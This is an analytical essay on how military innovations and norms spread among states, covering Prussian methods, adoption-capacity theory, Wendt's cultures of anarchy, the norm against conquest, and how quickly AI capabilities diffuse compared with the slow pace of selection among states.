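South America had no major war between 1884 and 1929, so Prussian methods spread across the continent without being tested in one. They probably did help governments against rebels at home. Large revolts led by people outside the state fell from about 22 per decade between 1830 and 1899 to 9 per decade in the next thirty years. A president who feared rebels more than an attack by Chile would have had reason to keep the new army.

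### The cost of adopting an innovation

Waltz thought that states would copy successful weapons fairly quickly. In a 2010 book, the political scientist Michael Horowitz used what he calls adoption-capacity theory to try to explain many cases, including Argentina's delay. As the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Diffusion of Military Power* summarises it, to adopt an innovation a state needs both the money to buy or build it and an organisation that can change its recruiting, training or operations to suit.

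An innovation's effect on the balance of power depends on what states need to adopt it. When it mainly costs money, rich states adopt it and stay ahead. When it mainly disrupts organisations, a leading military may do badly, because its senior officers built their careers on the old way of fighting. When it is cheap and easy to absorb, every state soon has it, so being first brings little lasting advantage.

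States have struggled both to see what aircraft carriers were good for and to operate them. According to *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz 2018), the British navy invented the carrier in 1918 but saw it mainly as a way to launch planes that would spot targets for battleships. Britain had the best battleships in the world and admirals who knew how to use them. The United States and Japan, which had less invested in battleships, turned the carrier into a floating airfield with striking power of its own. Even then, the carrier was hard to copy, because its crew has to launch and recover aircraft at sea and coordinate them with other ships. The Soviet Union tried for decades without success. By 2018, China had worked on carriers for about twenty years and was only beginning to operate them competently. It commissioned its third in November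 2025.

Nuclear weapons also cost an enormous amount, but they require less change in the rest of the armed forces. Even a crude bomb is a terrible threat, so a state can gain a great deal without matching the best arsenal or retraining its whole army. North Korea and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons, and neither has an aircraft carrier. Horowitz's theory explains this contrast well, but it explains less well why Germany and Japan, which could afford the bomb, have never built one. Both rely on an American security guarantee, so an alliance can substitute for copying, and in their case politics mattered more than the ability to build a bomb.

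A theorist could also explain any failure to adopt by saying the organisation lacked the capacity. To avoid this, the theorist has to measure capacity beforehand. Horowitz suggests looking at how much a military spends on research, how old it is and how broadly it defines its main task.

### Does a more even balance of power speed up adoption?

If danger drives copying, technology should spread faster when more states are close enough in strength to threaten one another. Milner and Solstad test this in *Technological Change and the International System* across nearly 160 countries and 20 technologies, including railways, electricity, telephones and tractors, from 1820 to 2008.

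They begin with a model of a government under pressure. Firms that would lose from a new technology offer the government support if it blocks the technology, and consumers offer support if it lets the technology in. All of them would suffer if the country lost a dispute with a foreign state, and more technology improves its chances. When both groups are offering support, the government chooses the level of encouragement, s, that makes this sum as large as possible:

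3V(s; τ) + g_f(s) + g_c(s)

- V is the security payoff, which rises with s. It counts three times because the government, firms and consumers all value it.
- g_f is what firms gain or lose directly from the technology, and it falls as s rises.
- g_c is what consumers gain directly, and it rises with s.
- τ measures how competitive the system is. It equals the chance of a dispute divided by γ, which measures how widely states differ in strength.

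The division by γ reflects the greater value of extra strength when opponents are closely matched. Suppose possible opponents are spread evenly over a 100-point scale of strength. A state that gains 5 points overtakes 5 percent of them. If the same opponents are packed into 40 points, the same gain takes it past 12.5 percent. The government then has more reason to resist the firms, and the firms have less reason to object.

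To measure how unequal states are, Milner and Solstad use an index of system concentration:

√[(Σπ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

In this formula, n is the number of states and π is each state's share of the world's capabilities. That share is the average of the state's shares of total population, urban population, soldiers, military spending, energy use, and iron and steel production. The index is 0 if all states are equal and 1 if one state has all the capabilities. In a region of ten states where two hold 40 percent each and the others split the rest equally, the index is 0.5. If four states hold 20 percent each and the other six split the rest equally, it is 0.27.

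Milner and Solstad find that technologies spread faster when power is less concentrated. With the index of concentration at its average of 0.28, the use of a technology per person grew by about 4.3 percent a year. With the index one standard deviation lower, at 0.24, it grew by 5.6 percent. Over twenty years, use would grow to 2.3 times its starting level at the first rate and about 3 times at the second. States also responded more to their neighbours' adoption when power was less concentrated. When Milner and Solstad left out televisions and cash machines, which hardly help a country in a conflict, the relationship became about 20 percent stronger.

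Changes in concentration also helped predict later changes in adoption, but not the other way round. This makes it less likely that new technology was simply redistributing power, though a third development could still have affected concentration first and adoption a few years later.

The main analysis has more than 80,000 observations, but this overstates the evidence. Every country has the same concentration score in a given year, so there are only 188 years to compare, and neighbouring years are much alike. In the yearly data, concentration alone accounts for about 40 percent of the variation in the pace of adoption. Its estimated effect shrinks by about a third once Milner and Solstad take account of how democratic the world was. When there are few leading powers, they may also find it easier to agree to withhold technology, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear technology.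 Adoption would then slow even if other governments were just as keen to copy.

Milner and Solstad's case study is Sweden, where parliament had rejected state funding for railways for more than a quarter of a century. It changed its mind soon after the Crimean War broke out in October 1853. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared railways to fortifications, and by the early 1870s they took almost 15 percent of government revenue. The Swedes had long known that railways could carry troops, so a new sense of danger explains the timing better than a new discovery. But the concentration of power had fallen by only a third of a standard deviation since 1845, enough by Milner and Solstad's estimate to speed adoption by less than half a percentage point a year. The war itself probably frightened the Swedes more than the distribution of power did.

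Japan's earlier history fits their argument too. During the civil wars of the sixteenth century, Japanese armies eagerly adopted European firearms, and by the end of the century they reportedly fought with more guns than any European nation. After unifying the country, the Tokugawa restricted gun-making and foreign contact for two centuries. With no rivals left to fear at home, they could let the use of guns decline, even though copying them had been successful.

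### Copying badly

Governments often copy only part of what they see. Between 1950 and 1991 the United States trained thousands of Indonesian officers, yet Laksmana finds that Indonesia's army kept its own doctrine of people's war. Washington used the training mainly to win support against communism rather than to rebuild the army. Officers valued higher education for the patronage it brought, and American training did not measurably help their careers. Only about 16 percent of 677 army generals had received any American training. Indonesia had the contact with a successful model that Meiji Japan had to pay for, but its army did little to reward officers for using what they had learned.

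Organisations can resist change for years even when their government wants it. Russia attempted military reforms in 1992, 1997 and 2003 without transforming its forces, as Dall'Agnol (2022) recounts in *From Offsetting to Emulation*. Russia began a much larger reform in 2008.

A state can also copy another's methods thoroughly and be mistaken to do so. Japan's army adopted a belief in frontal attack from Germany. In capturing Port Arthur from Russia in 1905, it suffered about 58,000 casualties to Russia's 31,000. Japan won the war, which made the method look better than it was. The army's leaders blamed a lack of fighting spirit rather than the tactics, and the infantry manual of 1928 still stressed the attack.

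States also make mistakes when they copy for prestige or fashion. In his 2018 article, Horowitz cites Theo Farrell's research on the Irish army, which imitated more powerful armies after independence even where this did not serve its interests. Kuo argues in *Following the Leader* that most countries neglect their particular security needs and adopt whichever type of alliance is dominant at the time. Kuo describes the failure of the Arab League's 1950 defence treaty, which never produced an effective combined force. But this failure does not prove that Arab governments chose the alliance for fashion. They had a real enemy in Israel, and they distrusted one another too much to fight it together.

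States are still tempted to copy the great powers. King's College London's *A realistic defence for emerging countries* warns that smaller versions of great powers' forces rarely suit emerging states, most of which need to defend their own territory rather than send fleets across oceans. Brazil had a similar problem in 1910. It had just bought two of the most powerful battleships in the world but had not copied the kind of service needed to run them, and their crews mutinied because the navy still flogged its sailors.

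These copying mistakes leave some room for selection because they maintain variety that perfect copying would remove. Alchian pointed out that firms that imitate others clumsily sometimes hit on an improvement by accident. But selection also requires contests that separate good copies from bad ones, and such contests are rare.

Selection might work better on the ability to copy. Horowitz's theory implies that some militaries absorb new methods more easily than others, and such differences can last for decades. A state that is always slow to adapt should therefore lose rank over time. But skill at copying does not guarantee safety. Japan was perhaps the most successful imitator in modern history, yet it lost its sovereignty in 1945 and remained under American occupation until 1952.

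### Copying AI and the war in Ukraine

In 2018 Horowitz compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine, a general-purpose technology rather than a single weapon. He thought it would spread quickly if armies could adapt commercial products, and more slowly if the important uses came from secret military research or needed computing power that few countries could afford. He also expected AI to appeal to rich countries with few recruits, such as Australia and Israel.

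Since then, armies have most readily copied what they could buy. Horowitz considered Project Maven, an American programme that used AI to analyse drone video, an easy case because it threatened no powerful group of officers. In 2025 NATO bought a version of the system that grew out of it. Under a defence strategy of January 2026, the United States aims to put new commercial AI models into military use within 30 days of their release. China is following similar ideas. At a parade in September 2025 it showed uncrewed combat aircraft like those the United States and Australia were developing to fly alongside piloted fighters.

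The war in Ukraine has shown how fast enemies can learn from each other. Ukraine made its drone forces a separate branch of the military in 2024, and Russia did the same the next year. Both sides have fitted some drones with software that can steer towards a target after jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Russia first bought Iran's cheap Shahed attack drones and then built them itself. In December 2025 the United States announced that it had sent drones modelled on the same Iranian design to the Middle East. The appeal of these drones comes more from their low cost than from AI, but they show that the strongest military in the world will copy a much weaker one.

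Copying a drone is easier than working out what its success in Ukraine means for another army. Drones have mattered so much there partly because neither side controls the air and both have at times run short of shells. An army that expects to have air superiority, or to fight across an ocean, could copy Ukraine's methods faithfully and still be poorly prepared for the war it expects.

Computing power also limits copying, since training an advanced model takes far more of it than running one. The United States has restricted exports of the best AI chips to China since 2022 to make copying harder. Organisations also slow adoption. Horowitz noted that an air force led by fighter pilots had hesitated over uncrewed aircraft, and that the US military had declined to fund the X-47B, a drone that could land on a carrier by itself.

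Ukraine's advantage comes partly from habits that other states can't buy. Its units tell manufacturers what failed at the front, and the manufacturers can change a design within weeks. In August 2023 the United States set out to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years through its Replicator programme, and fell well short. It had far more money than Ukraine, but its procurement system was designed to buy small numbers of expensive machines over many years.

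## Can states change the conditions they compete under?

Governments can adapt to the competition they face, for example by copying a neighbour's drones, but they can also try to change it. If most governments stopped seizing territory and helped defend countries whose territory was still attacked, a country with a poor army might last as long as one with a good army. Alexander Wendt, a constructivist political scientist, argues that states have already gone some way towards this. Constructivists think shared ideas do more than weapons or wealth to determine how states treat one another.

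### Enemies, rivals and friends

In *Anarchy is what States Make of it*, Wendt (1992) agreed with neorealists that states live in a self-help system, in which each looks after its own security, but denied that anarchy makes them do so. A government can't work out whom to fear from anarchy alone. During the Cold War, the United States worried about Soviet missiles and not about British ones, although both could have destroyed American cities.

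Wendt imagines two states meeting for the first time, with no shared history and no desire for conquest, to show how fear might arise. He compares them to humans meeting aliens. If a thousand spaceships arrived and destroyed New York, we would fight. If a single ship arrived with an apparent message of peace, we would be wary but would probably try to reassure the visitors. They would interpret our reply and respond in turn. After many such exchanges, each side would have firm expectations of the other and might come to see itself as the other's enemy or partner. Wendt thinks states taught one another self-help in this way. He doesn't think they can easily unlearn it, because a government that trusts its neighbours in a suspicious world may suffer badly.

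Seven years later, in *Social Theory of International Politics*, Wendt described three cultures that can exist under anarchy and named them after Hobbes, Locke and Kant.

| Culture | How states see one another | How they use force | What happens to weak states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbesian | As enemies with no right to exist | Without limits, except those of their own strength | Stronger states conquer most of them |
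| Lockean | As rivals with a right to exist, though perhaps not to every province they hold | To win territory or advantage, but not to destroy one another | Most survive |
| Kantian | As friends | Never against one another, but together against an outside attacker | The others defend them |

In Wendt's view, Lockean culture has prevailed since the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, and the North Atlantic states have moved towards Kantian culture since the Second World War.

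States can follow the rules of any of these cultures for three reasons. One government leaves its neighbour's land alone because it would lose the war, another because conquest would cost more than the land is worth, and a third because it believes it has no right to the land. All three behave the same way, so it is hard to tell how much their ideas matter. But the first government may attack once it has a stronger army, and the second once the land becomes more valuable.

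### Wendt on natural selection

Wendt gives natural selection a limited role, whereas many critics of the Darwinian model reject it outright. He first disputes Waltz's assumption that states were self-regarding before they had any dealings with one another. If every state had that trait from the start, selection would have no variation to act on. Wendt therefore treats self-interest as a trait that a state may have or lack. He accepts that people favour their own group, but points out that this is different from attacking others.

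Suppose that in an early system without rules, a few states happened to be aggressive. They would gain at the expense of their neighbours, who would have to become more like them or disappear. Wendt considers this a good explanation of how the first state systems became violent, and thinks Carneiro's estimates of the fall in the number of political units support it. He adds that imitation may have mattered more because it is faster. A ruler who sees a trusting neighbour destroyed can change policy within the year.

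However, Wendt thinks natural selection explains very little about modern states, because it works only when survival is difficult. Germany and Japan suffered catastrophic defeats in 1945, yet both are again rich and independent. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a large coalition reversed the conquest. Realists could answer that states are harder to kill than people, but Wendt replies that this doesn't explain why weak states survive alongside strong ones. In his 1992 article, he argued that the United States doesn't conquer the Bahamas, and Nigeria doesn't seize Togo, because states recognize one another's sovereignty, meaning the right to rule their own territory.

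As evidence, Wendt cites David Strang's study of European expansion since 1415. States that Europeans recognised as sovereign survived much more often than those they did not. The Aztec and Inca empires fell, while Singapore and Monaco flourish today. The comparison is suggestive, but recognised states also tended to have European weapons and allies, so recognition may not fully explain their survival.

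Recognition also failed to save Poland, whose sovereignty Russia, Prussia and Austria had all recognised before they divided it. Most of the violent state deaths in Fazal's data came before 1945, up to three centuries after Westphalia. If mutual recognition keeps weak states alive, it seems to have needed something else to do so reliably.

Wendt's argument also applies mainly to selection through elimination. States that never fear for their survival can still grow at different rates, as Lewontin's bacteria did, so selection through growth can continue.

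### Beavers and borders

Wendt describes what biologists call niche construction, although he does not use the term. In niche construction, organisms alter their environment and so alter the selection pressures on themselves and their descendants. When a beaver dams a stream, its young grow up in a deep pond, where swimming well matters more than it would in a shallow stream.

Lewontin expressed the idea in a pair of equations:

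dO/dt = f(O, E)

dE/dt = g(O, E)

O stands for the traits of the organisms and E for their environment. The left-hand sides are their rates of change over time, and f and g are the rules that govern those changes. Both equations contain O, so organisms help to produce the conditions that later select among them. In a simpler theory of adaptation, the second equation would contain only E. The climate, for example, would change independently of the organisms, and they would adjust to it.

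For states, O could be the share of governments that are ready to conquer, and E the chance that other states will reverse a conquest. Suppose a province is worth 10 units to a conqueror, and losing it again in a war costs the conqueror 20. If other states reverse conquests with probability p, the expected gain is:

10(1 − p) − 20p = 10 − 30p

A conqueror can expect to gain 4 units when other states reverse one conquest in five, but to lose 5 when they reverse half. Readiness to conquer therefore helps a state at the lower rate of reversal and harms it at the higher one, even if its army is equally good in both cases. Deterrence can also weaken. If several conquests go unpunished, governments will think reversal less likely, and more of them may attempt conquest.

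Selection continues in the safer world, but it favours different traits. A large army is worth less there, and a small population is less of a handicap. But the analogy with beavers has limits. A beaver family that builds a dam gets most of the benefit, while a rule against conquest protects every state, including those that do nothing to uphold it. Governments can also change their environment on purpose, as they tried to in 1945 by signing the United Nations Charter, which forbids the use of force against another state's territory.

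### Did a norm end conquest?

In 2001 the political scientist Mark Zacher described a "territorial integrity norm", a rule that states should not use force to change the borders between them. He counted forty attempts to take territory since the Second World War, of which relatively few had succeeded. Fazal also attributes much of the decline in violent state death after 1945 to the norm. She thinks the norm succeeded largely because the United States supported it and limited what vulnerable states' neighbours could do to them.

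The norm against conquest covers only some violations of sovereignty. Fazal (2022), in *The Return of Conquest?*, counts certain occupations as violent state deaths, including those that followed the American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq. The United States overthrew both governments but did not try to take their land. The norm can therefore preserve a country's borders without protecting its regime.

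Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, used more complete data and came to a different conclusion. Attempts to conquer whole states had indeed become rare. He found only four:

- North Korea's attack on South Korea in 1950
- North Vietnam's conquest of South Vietnam in 1975
- Indonesia's annexation of East Timor in 1975
- Iraq's annexation of Kuwait in 1990

Attempts to take parts of states, however, remained far more common than earlier studies had recognised. Before 1945, conquerors often started a war and then tried to occupy a large territory, but since then they have more often seized a small area and tried to avoid a war. Altman calls this a *fait accompli*, and finds that states increasingly chose places with few inhabitants and no garrison. In 1995, for example, the Philippines discovered that China had built structures on Mischief Reef, an uninhabited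 reef that both countries claimed.

Such seizures can bring a net gain even when larger conquests do not. Suppose a reef is worth only 1 unit, but other states reverse only one seizure in fifty because they think the reef is too small to fight over. If a failed seizure still loses 20 units, the expected gain is 0.98 − 0.40 = 0.58. Small seizures are still risky. In 1999 Pakistani troops occupied mountain posts near Kargil that Indian soldiers had left for the winter, and India fought to get them back.

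Altman infers that states are still willing to change borders by force, but avoid aggression that is likely to cause a war. If they objected to taking land in itself, small seizures should have declined along with large conquests. He concludes that large conquests declined because war did, and that most of the evidence for the norm's effect does not hold up in the new data. This is a serious problem for Zacher's explanation, but the norm could still have a more limited effect. Large conquests may be more likely to cause wars partly because other governments consider them intolerable.

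Many small seizures of territory have little to do with the value of the land. Altman and Lee argue in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* (2022) that people often seize territory to be seen seizing it, and that military officers may do so to advance their careers. Competition inside a state can therefore produce conquests that add little to the state's power.

### Weapons, profits and cheaper control

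Nuclear weapons are another possible explanation for why large conquests are rare. They give the great powers good reason not to attack one another, and they protect some allies. But neither Nigeria nor Togo has them, and Nigeria has not conquered Togo. Nuclear weapons can also protect a conqueror, since fear of nuclear war is one reason NATO did not send its own troops to fight Russia in Ukraine.

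Conquest may also have become less profitable. A conqueror can take over a wheat field more easily than a software company, whose staff may leave the country, and nationalism has made foreign populations more expensive to govern. Yet the political scientist Peter Liberman argued in the 1990s that occupiers could still extract a great deal from industrial economies, as Nazi Germany did in western Europe. Kuwait's oil would also have been extremely profitable for Iraq if it had kept the country.

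Stephen Krasner's explanation, which Fiammenghi (2018) endorses in *Anarchy is what states make of it*, is that powerful states can control weak ones through loans, military bases or trade with less effort than governing them would take. This fits American relations with the Bahamas at least as well as respect for sovereignty does. If it is right, counts of state deaths underestimate how much weak states lose.

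The norm also failed to prevent conquest at first. Members of the League of Nations promised in 1919 to respect and defend one another's territory, but Japan seized Manchuria from China in 1931 and Italy conquered Ethiopia in 1936; all four were League members. Between 1919 and 1945, the wording of the rule changed much less than the power of the states prepared to enforce it. Enforcement could still be selective. The United States led the coalition that freed Kuwait, but it had acquiesced when Indonesia, a friendly government, annexed East Timor.

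No single explanation fits all these cases. Nuclear weapons best explain restraint among great powers, while a norm and American power together best explain the response in Kuwait. For the many weak states that nobody has tried to conquer, low profits from conquest, easier ways to control them and respect for sovereignty would each lead to the same result.

### The norm in 2026

The norm against conquest is weaker in 2026 than it was in 1991, when a coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Russia tried to capture the whole of Ukraine in 2022 and later claimed to annex four of its regions. That October, 143 members of the United Nations voted to condemn the annexations and five voted against. In February 2025 the General Assembly again called on Russia to withdraw, but only 93 members voted in favour, and the United States voted against.

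RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) described the norm against conquest as "crumbling" and warned that other powers might be tempted to seize land if Russia kept Ukrainian territory, especially if other countries recognised the transfer. Fazal had warned in 2007 that violent state death could become common again if American power or preferences changed. In January 2025 Donald Trump refused to rule out using force to acquire Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, an American ally. A year later he said he would not use force, but he still wanted the island.

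Even so, governments have not returned to treating conquest as a victor's normal right. Russia staged referendums in the regions it claimed, which would have been unnecessary if it had expected others to accept conquest openly. Altman's new book, summarised in the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), covers 175 conquest attempts between 1918 and 2024 and confirms that small seizures have persisted while large ones have become less common. The restraint on taking whole countries has therefore held better than the restraint on taking parts of them, which was never very strong.

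### What if one state is lying, or changes its mind?

The political scientist Dale Copeland replied to Wendt in 2000 that states cannot be sure of one another's intentions, especially future ones, which Mearsheimer also assumes. A hostile government has good reason to behave like a friendly one until it is ready to attack.

Suppose we think there is a 20 percent chance that the aliens are hostile, and that peaceful aliens would send a friendly message 90 percent of the time and hostile ones 50 percent of the time. After a friendly message, the chance falls to 12 percent. But if hostile aliens know that a friendly message will give them time, they may send one just as often as peaceful aliens would. Then we learn nothing from the message, and the chance stays at 20 percent.

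A government can also make a promise sincerely and then lose power to one that breaks it. Germany accepted its borders with France and Belgium in the Locarno treaties of 1925. The government of the time may well have meant it, but Hitler's government invaded both countries in 1940.

Wendt answers that no knowledge is completely certain, and that we should ask whether states are uncertain enough to justify assuming the worst. He thinks it would be crazy for Norway and Sweden to treat each other as enemies. His argument is convincing for those two countries, which have been at peace for two centuries, but less so for two great powers with a short record of trust, because each could do the other far more damage.

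Realists also argue that a single aggressor can force everyone else to arm. Wendt concedes much of this, writing that "one predator will best a hundred pacifists", but he thinks the damage depends on when the aggressor appears. Suppose one state in the region of ten raises an army of 300,000 and the others have 100,000 soldiers each. A victim that fights alone will probably lose, but with three allies it has the larger force. Those allies may come if the nine already trust one another, but if they have spent decades preparing to fight one another, each may stay home to guard its own border.

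### Fiammenghi's re-examination

Fiammenghi thinks Wendt's slogan is true but trivial if it means that states' identities can change and that people created international politics, both of which Waltz knew. He thinks it is wrong if it means that all the states in a system share a set of norms that makes them peaceful or warlike.

According to Fiammenghi, Waltz never assumed that every state was selfish and claimed only that a system stays competitive unless nearly all of its members become permanently peaceful. That condition is hard to meet. If each of 195 states had an independent 1 percent chance of turning aggressive in a decade, the chance that none did would be only 14 percent. But a weak aggressive state such as Togo would not force Japan to arm. For eight great powers with the same risk, the chance that none turns aggressive is 92 percent over a decade and 45 percent over a century.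 Peace among the strongest states could therefore last for generations, but it would not be guaranteed.

Fiammenghi also argues that Wendt confuses shared knowledge with shared norms. In May 1940, Belgians and Germans both knew that their countries were enemies. Under Wendt's theory, the two countries would share a Hobbesian culture, whose members seek to destroy or enslave one another. But Belgium was only defending itself. This objection seems right, and it matters for selection because a peaceful state can behave like a warlike one without having acquired the same trait.

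Wendt's dates also fit the history poorly. He treats the Napoleonic Wars and the Second World War as temporary returns to Hobbesian culture. Fiammenghi adds the wars of Louis XIV, the Seven Years' War, the partitions of Poland, colonial conquest and the First World War, which leaves few years that fit the norm these events supposedly interrupted. He also notes that Hitler would probably have won without American intervention, so the return was temporary only because of who won the war.

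This is strong evidence against a single Lockean culture lasting from 1648 to 1945, but weaker evidence against Wendt's account of the period since. Western Europe became peaceful after 1945 while the United States dominated it militarily, and its governments also came to regard war with one another as unthinkable. Fiammenghi emphasises American dominance and Wendt the change in ideas, but the two happened together.

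### Are norms selected too?

If states copy norms as they copy armies, norms may also undergo cultural selection. Wendt argues that states imitate those they consider successful, but that ideas of success vary. Conquest, for example, once brought a ruler glory but now makes a state a pariah. A norm can therefore spread more easily if it changes which states others admire.

The rule against changing borders has spread partly because states copied it from one another. In the nineteenth century the new republics of Latin America agreed in principle to keep the boundaries of the old Spanish colonies. In 1964 African governments adopted a similar rule for the borders they had inherited from European empires. Most had weak armies and borders that a neighbour could easily dispute, so they had good reason to want the rule without first seeing states that lacked it disappear.

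Norms can also spread because they suit the powerful. Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity as an Etiquette of Thieves*, studies non-conquest in nineteenth-century imperialism, long before the international order to which most scholars attribute the norm against conquest. Empires that agree not to conquer a territory avoid fighting one another over it, whether or not the agreement helps the people who live there.

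Wars among states also affect which norms survive. A German victory in the Second World War would hardly have produced the United Nations Charter. But the outcome of one war is poor evidence that respect for borders made the winners stronger, because the Allies also had far more people, oil and factories.

A norm that benefits every state may still disappear if no state is willing to enforce it. Suppose stopping a conquest takes 10 units of resources and brings the world benefits worth 100. If a hundred states share the benefits equally, each gains 1 unit and would rather let others do the fighting. If one state has so much trade and so many allies that it gains 15 units, it will act alone. The United States has been in roughly that position since 1945. Any agreement to limit competition, including one on AI, would need states willing to use their own resources to enforce it. If the main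 enforcer decides it would gain more by taking territory itself, the other states have to share the burden of stopping a much stronger opponent.

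## How fast is selection among states compared with an AI transition?

Even if no state enforced a rule against conquest, selection among states would take time, because states with bad armies would have to lose wars, or other governments would have to see what went wrong and reform. The AI transition, in which AI takes over most of the work that a state's power depends on, could be over before much of this happens. Nobody knows how long the transition will last, but ten years is a convenient figure for calculations.

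### From 10 to 90 percent

Suppose 10 of 100 states have a useful trait, such as an army that buys new equipment quickly. The odds that a state picked at random has the trait are then 10 to 90, or 1/9. If the odds grow at a constant rate s per year, the share p of states that have the trait after t years satisfies this equation:

p/(1 − p) = (1/9) × e^(st)

At 90 percent the odds are 9, which is 81 times their starting value. The time from 10 to 90 percent is therefore:

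t = ln 81 / s = 2 ln 9 / s ≈ 4.4 / s

If the trait spreads by elimination, s is the death rate of states without it minus the death rate of states with it. If it spreads by copying, the formula assumes that governments adopt it faster when more states already have it. With s = 0.1, 1 percent of the states without the trait adopt it in a year when 10 percent of all states have it, and 5 percent adopt it in a year when 50 percent do.

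The rates in this table are invented:

| How the trait spreads | s per year | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Each year 0.2% of states without the trait die, and none with it | 0.002 | About 2,200 |
| Governments copy it at a moderate pace | 0.1 | About 44 |
| Governments copy it very quickly | 1.5 | About 3 |

If no new states formed, elimination would have shrunk the 100 states to 11 by the time 90 percent of them had the trait.

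### Real death rates

Fazal counted 35 violent state deaths and 50 state deaths of all kinds between 1816 and 1992, which allows a better estimate than 0.2 percent. If her list averaged about 70 states, which is only a rough guess, then 0.28 percent of states died violently each year and 0.40 percent died from any cause. A trait would need about 1,600 years to spread at the lower rate and 1,100 at the higher. Butcher and Griffiths's longer list, which includes many small kingdoms, implies an annual death rate of about 1 percent if it averaged 150 states, and that would cut the time to about 450 years.

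These times are probably underestimates, because they assume that states with the trait never die. If such states died half as often as the others, s would be half as large and the trait would take twice as long to spread. If violent deaths have fallen from 0.5 to 0.03 percent a year since 1945, in line with Fazal's results, the trait would now take nearly 15,000 years to spread.

Small societies without governments might be expected to die out much faster than states. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) measured how often they did in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, using anthropologists' records of warfare in New Guinea. Between about 2 and 31 percent of groups disappeared per generation, depending on the region, though many of their members survived and joined other groups. Assuming 25-year generations, the formula gives between 300 and 5,400 years for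 a trait to spread. Soltis and colleagues' own estimate was at least 500 to 1,000 years, and they concluded that selection among groups was too slow to explain faster cultural changes.

The states in Fazal's data died violently at a rate of about 7 percent per generation, well within the New Guinea range, so slow elimination is not unique to modern diplomacy. If states died at that rate during a ten-year transition, a trait that started in 10 percent of states would end in about 10.3 percent.

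### Deaths come in waves

An average rate of state deaths gives a poor picture of any particular decade. Rendall notes that state deaths follow a pattern biologists call punctuated equilibrium, in which long quiet periods separate short bursts of change. For states, the bursts came around the Franco-Prussian War and the two world wars.

Three waves in 177 years is an average of one every 59 years. If waves arrived at random at that rate, a ten-year transition would have about a 16 percent chance of containing the start of one. The decade would therefore most likely see hardly any state deaths, but if a wave began it would see many. Neither outcome would be close to the average of five or six deaths per decade among today's states.

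A single wave would still not complete the selection of a trait. Suppose a great war destroyed a fifth of the states without the trait and none of the states with it. The ratio of states with the trait to states without it would rise by a quarter, and it would take about twenty such wars to raise the trait's share from 10 to 90 percent. Real wars select less strongly than this, because a state's survival often depends more on its location than on its institutions.

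The bigger worry is that the AI transition may make a wave more likely. Rapid changes in relative strength could cause a great war, in which case the chance would be higher than 16 percent. Three past waves are too few to estimate how much higher.

### How long armies took to copy

Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906, and its large guns and high speed made older battleships look obsolete. By the end of 1913, seven of the eight great powers had ships of the same type in service, and Russia followed about a year later. Going from one power in eight to seven in eight within seven years implies a selection coefficient, s, of about 0.56 per year. At that rate a trait spreads from 10 to 90 percent in about eight years.

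States don't always start copying promptly. In 1841 Prussia adopted the needle gun, a rifle that soldiers could load from the rear while lying down. For about 25 years no other great power gave its infantry a comparable weapon. Then in 1866 Prussia defeated Austria, whose soldiers still loaded their rifles from the muzzle, and within two years France, Austria, Britain and Russia were all re-equipping their infantry. The war had persuaded them of the rifle's value far more effectively than Prussia's peacetime displays. A single value of s would hide both the long delay and the rush that followed.

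The United States tested the first nuclear weapon in 1945 and the Soviet Union followed in 1949, but only nine states have nuclear weapons today, less than 5 percent of all states. Cost, treaties and alliances stopped the spread before it reached 90 percent of states.

These examples are all weapons, and organisations take longer to copy. Japan's military reforms took about a generation. If AI can be copied as dreadnoughts were, ten years may be enough for most major powers to catch up. If governments have to rebuild their armies and ministries around it, many could still be rebuilding when the transition ends.

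### How fast AI is improving and spreading

Computing power is the easiest part of the AI transition to measure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. Growth was faster in 2023, at roughly sixfold, and the evidence for any further slowdown since then is not statistically significant.

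That figure covers new chips only. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the total stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports that the capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Diffusion needs a different measure, such as how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of the best open-weight model from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the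 Chinese company Moonshot, which was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The lag depends partly on the date and the test. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out, and that gap grows by a day each day until a better model replaces it. On a different index, Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. For cyberattack and defence skills, which matter more directly to armies, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives a lag of six to seven months. These comparisons leave out models that companies keep for internal use, so a government working with a leading company could be further ahead than they suggest.

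AI may also speed up its own development. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments on eight AI research problems. The model designed each experiment and interpreted the result, while a separate coding agent, the same for all models and humans, ran it on a single chip. The baseline was the best human attempt on each problem, drawn from 24 experts who did the same job. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as this baseline, though the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every fourteen months before.

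The quality of their final results has improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no acceleration in December 2025. A model can evidently reach an expert's score much sooner without achieving a much better final result. The problems were also easy to check and gave quick feedback, which is seldom true of designing a new submarine or reforming the tax system.

### A short lag can still be a large gap

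The effect of a lag depends on how much the leader improves in the meantime. A lag of a few months can therefore matter, even though it is much shorter than the 25 years that Prussia's rivals took to copy the needle gun. The table shows where a follower would stand if it were six months behind on various quantities.

| Quantity | Growth | Follower's level compared with the leader's |
|---|---|---|
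| An ordinary economy | 3% a year | 99% |
| Quality of final research results | Doubles every 14.6 months | 75% |
| Computing power of new chips | 2.5-fold a year | 63% |
| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6-fold a year | 47% |
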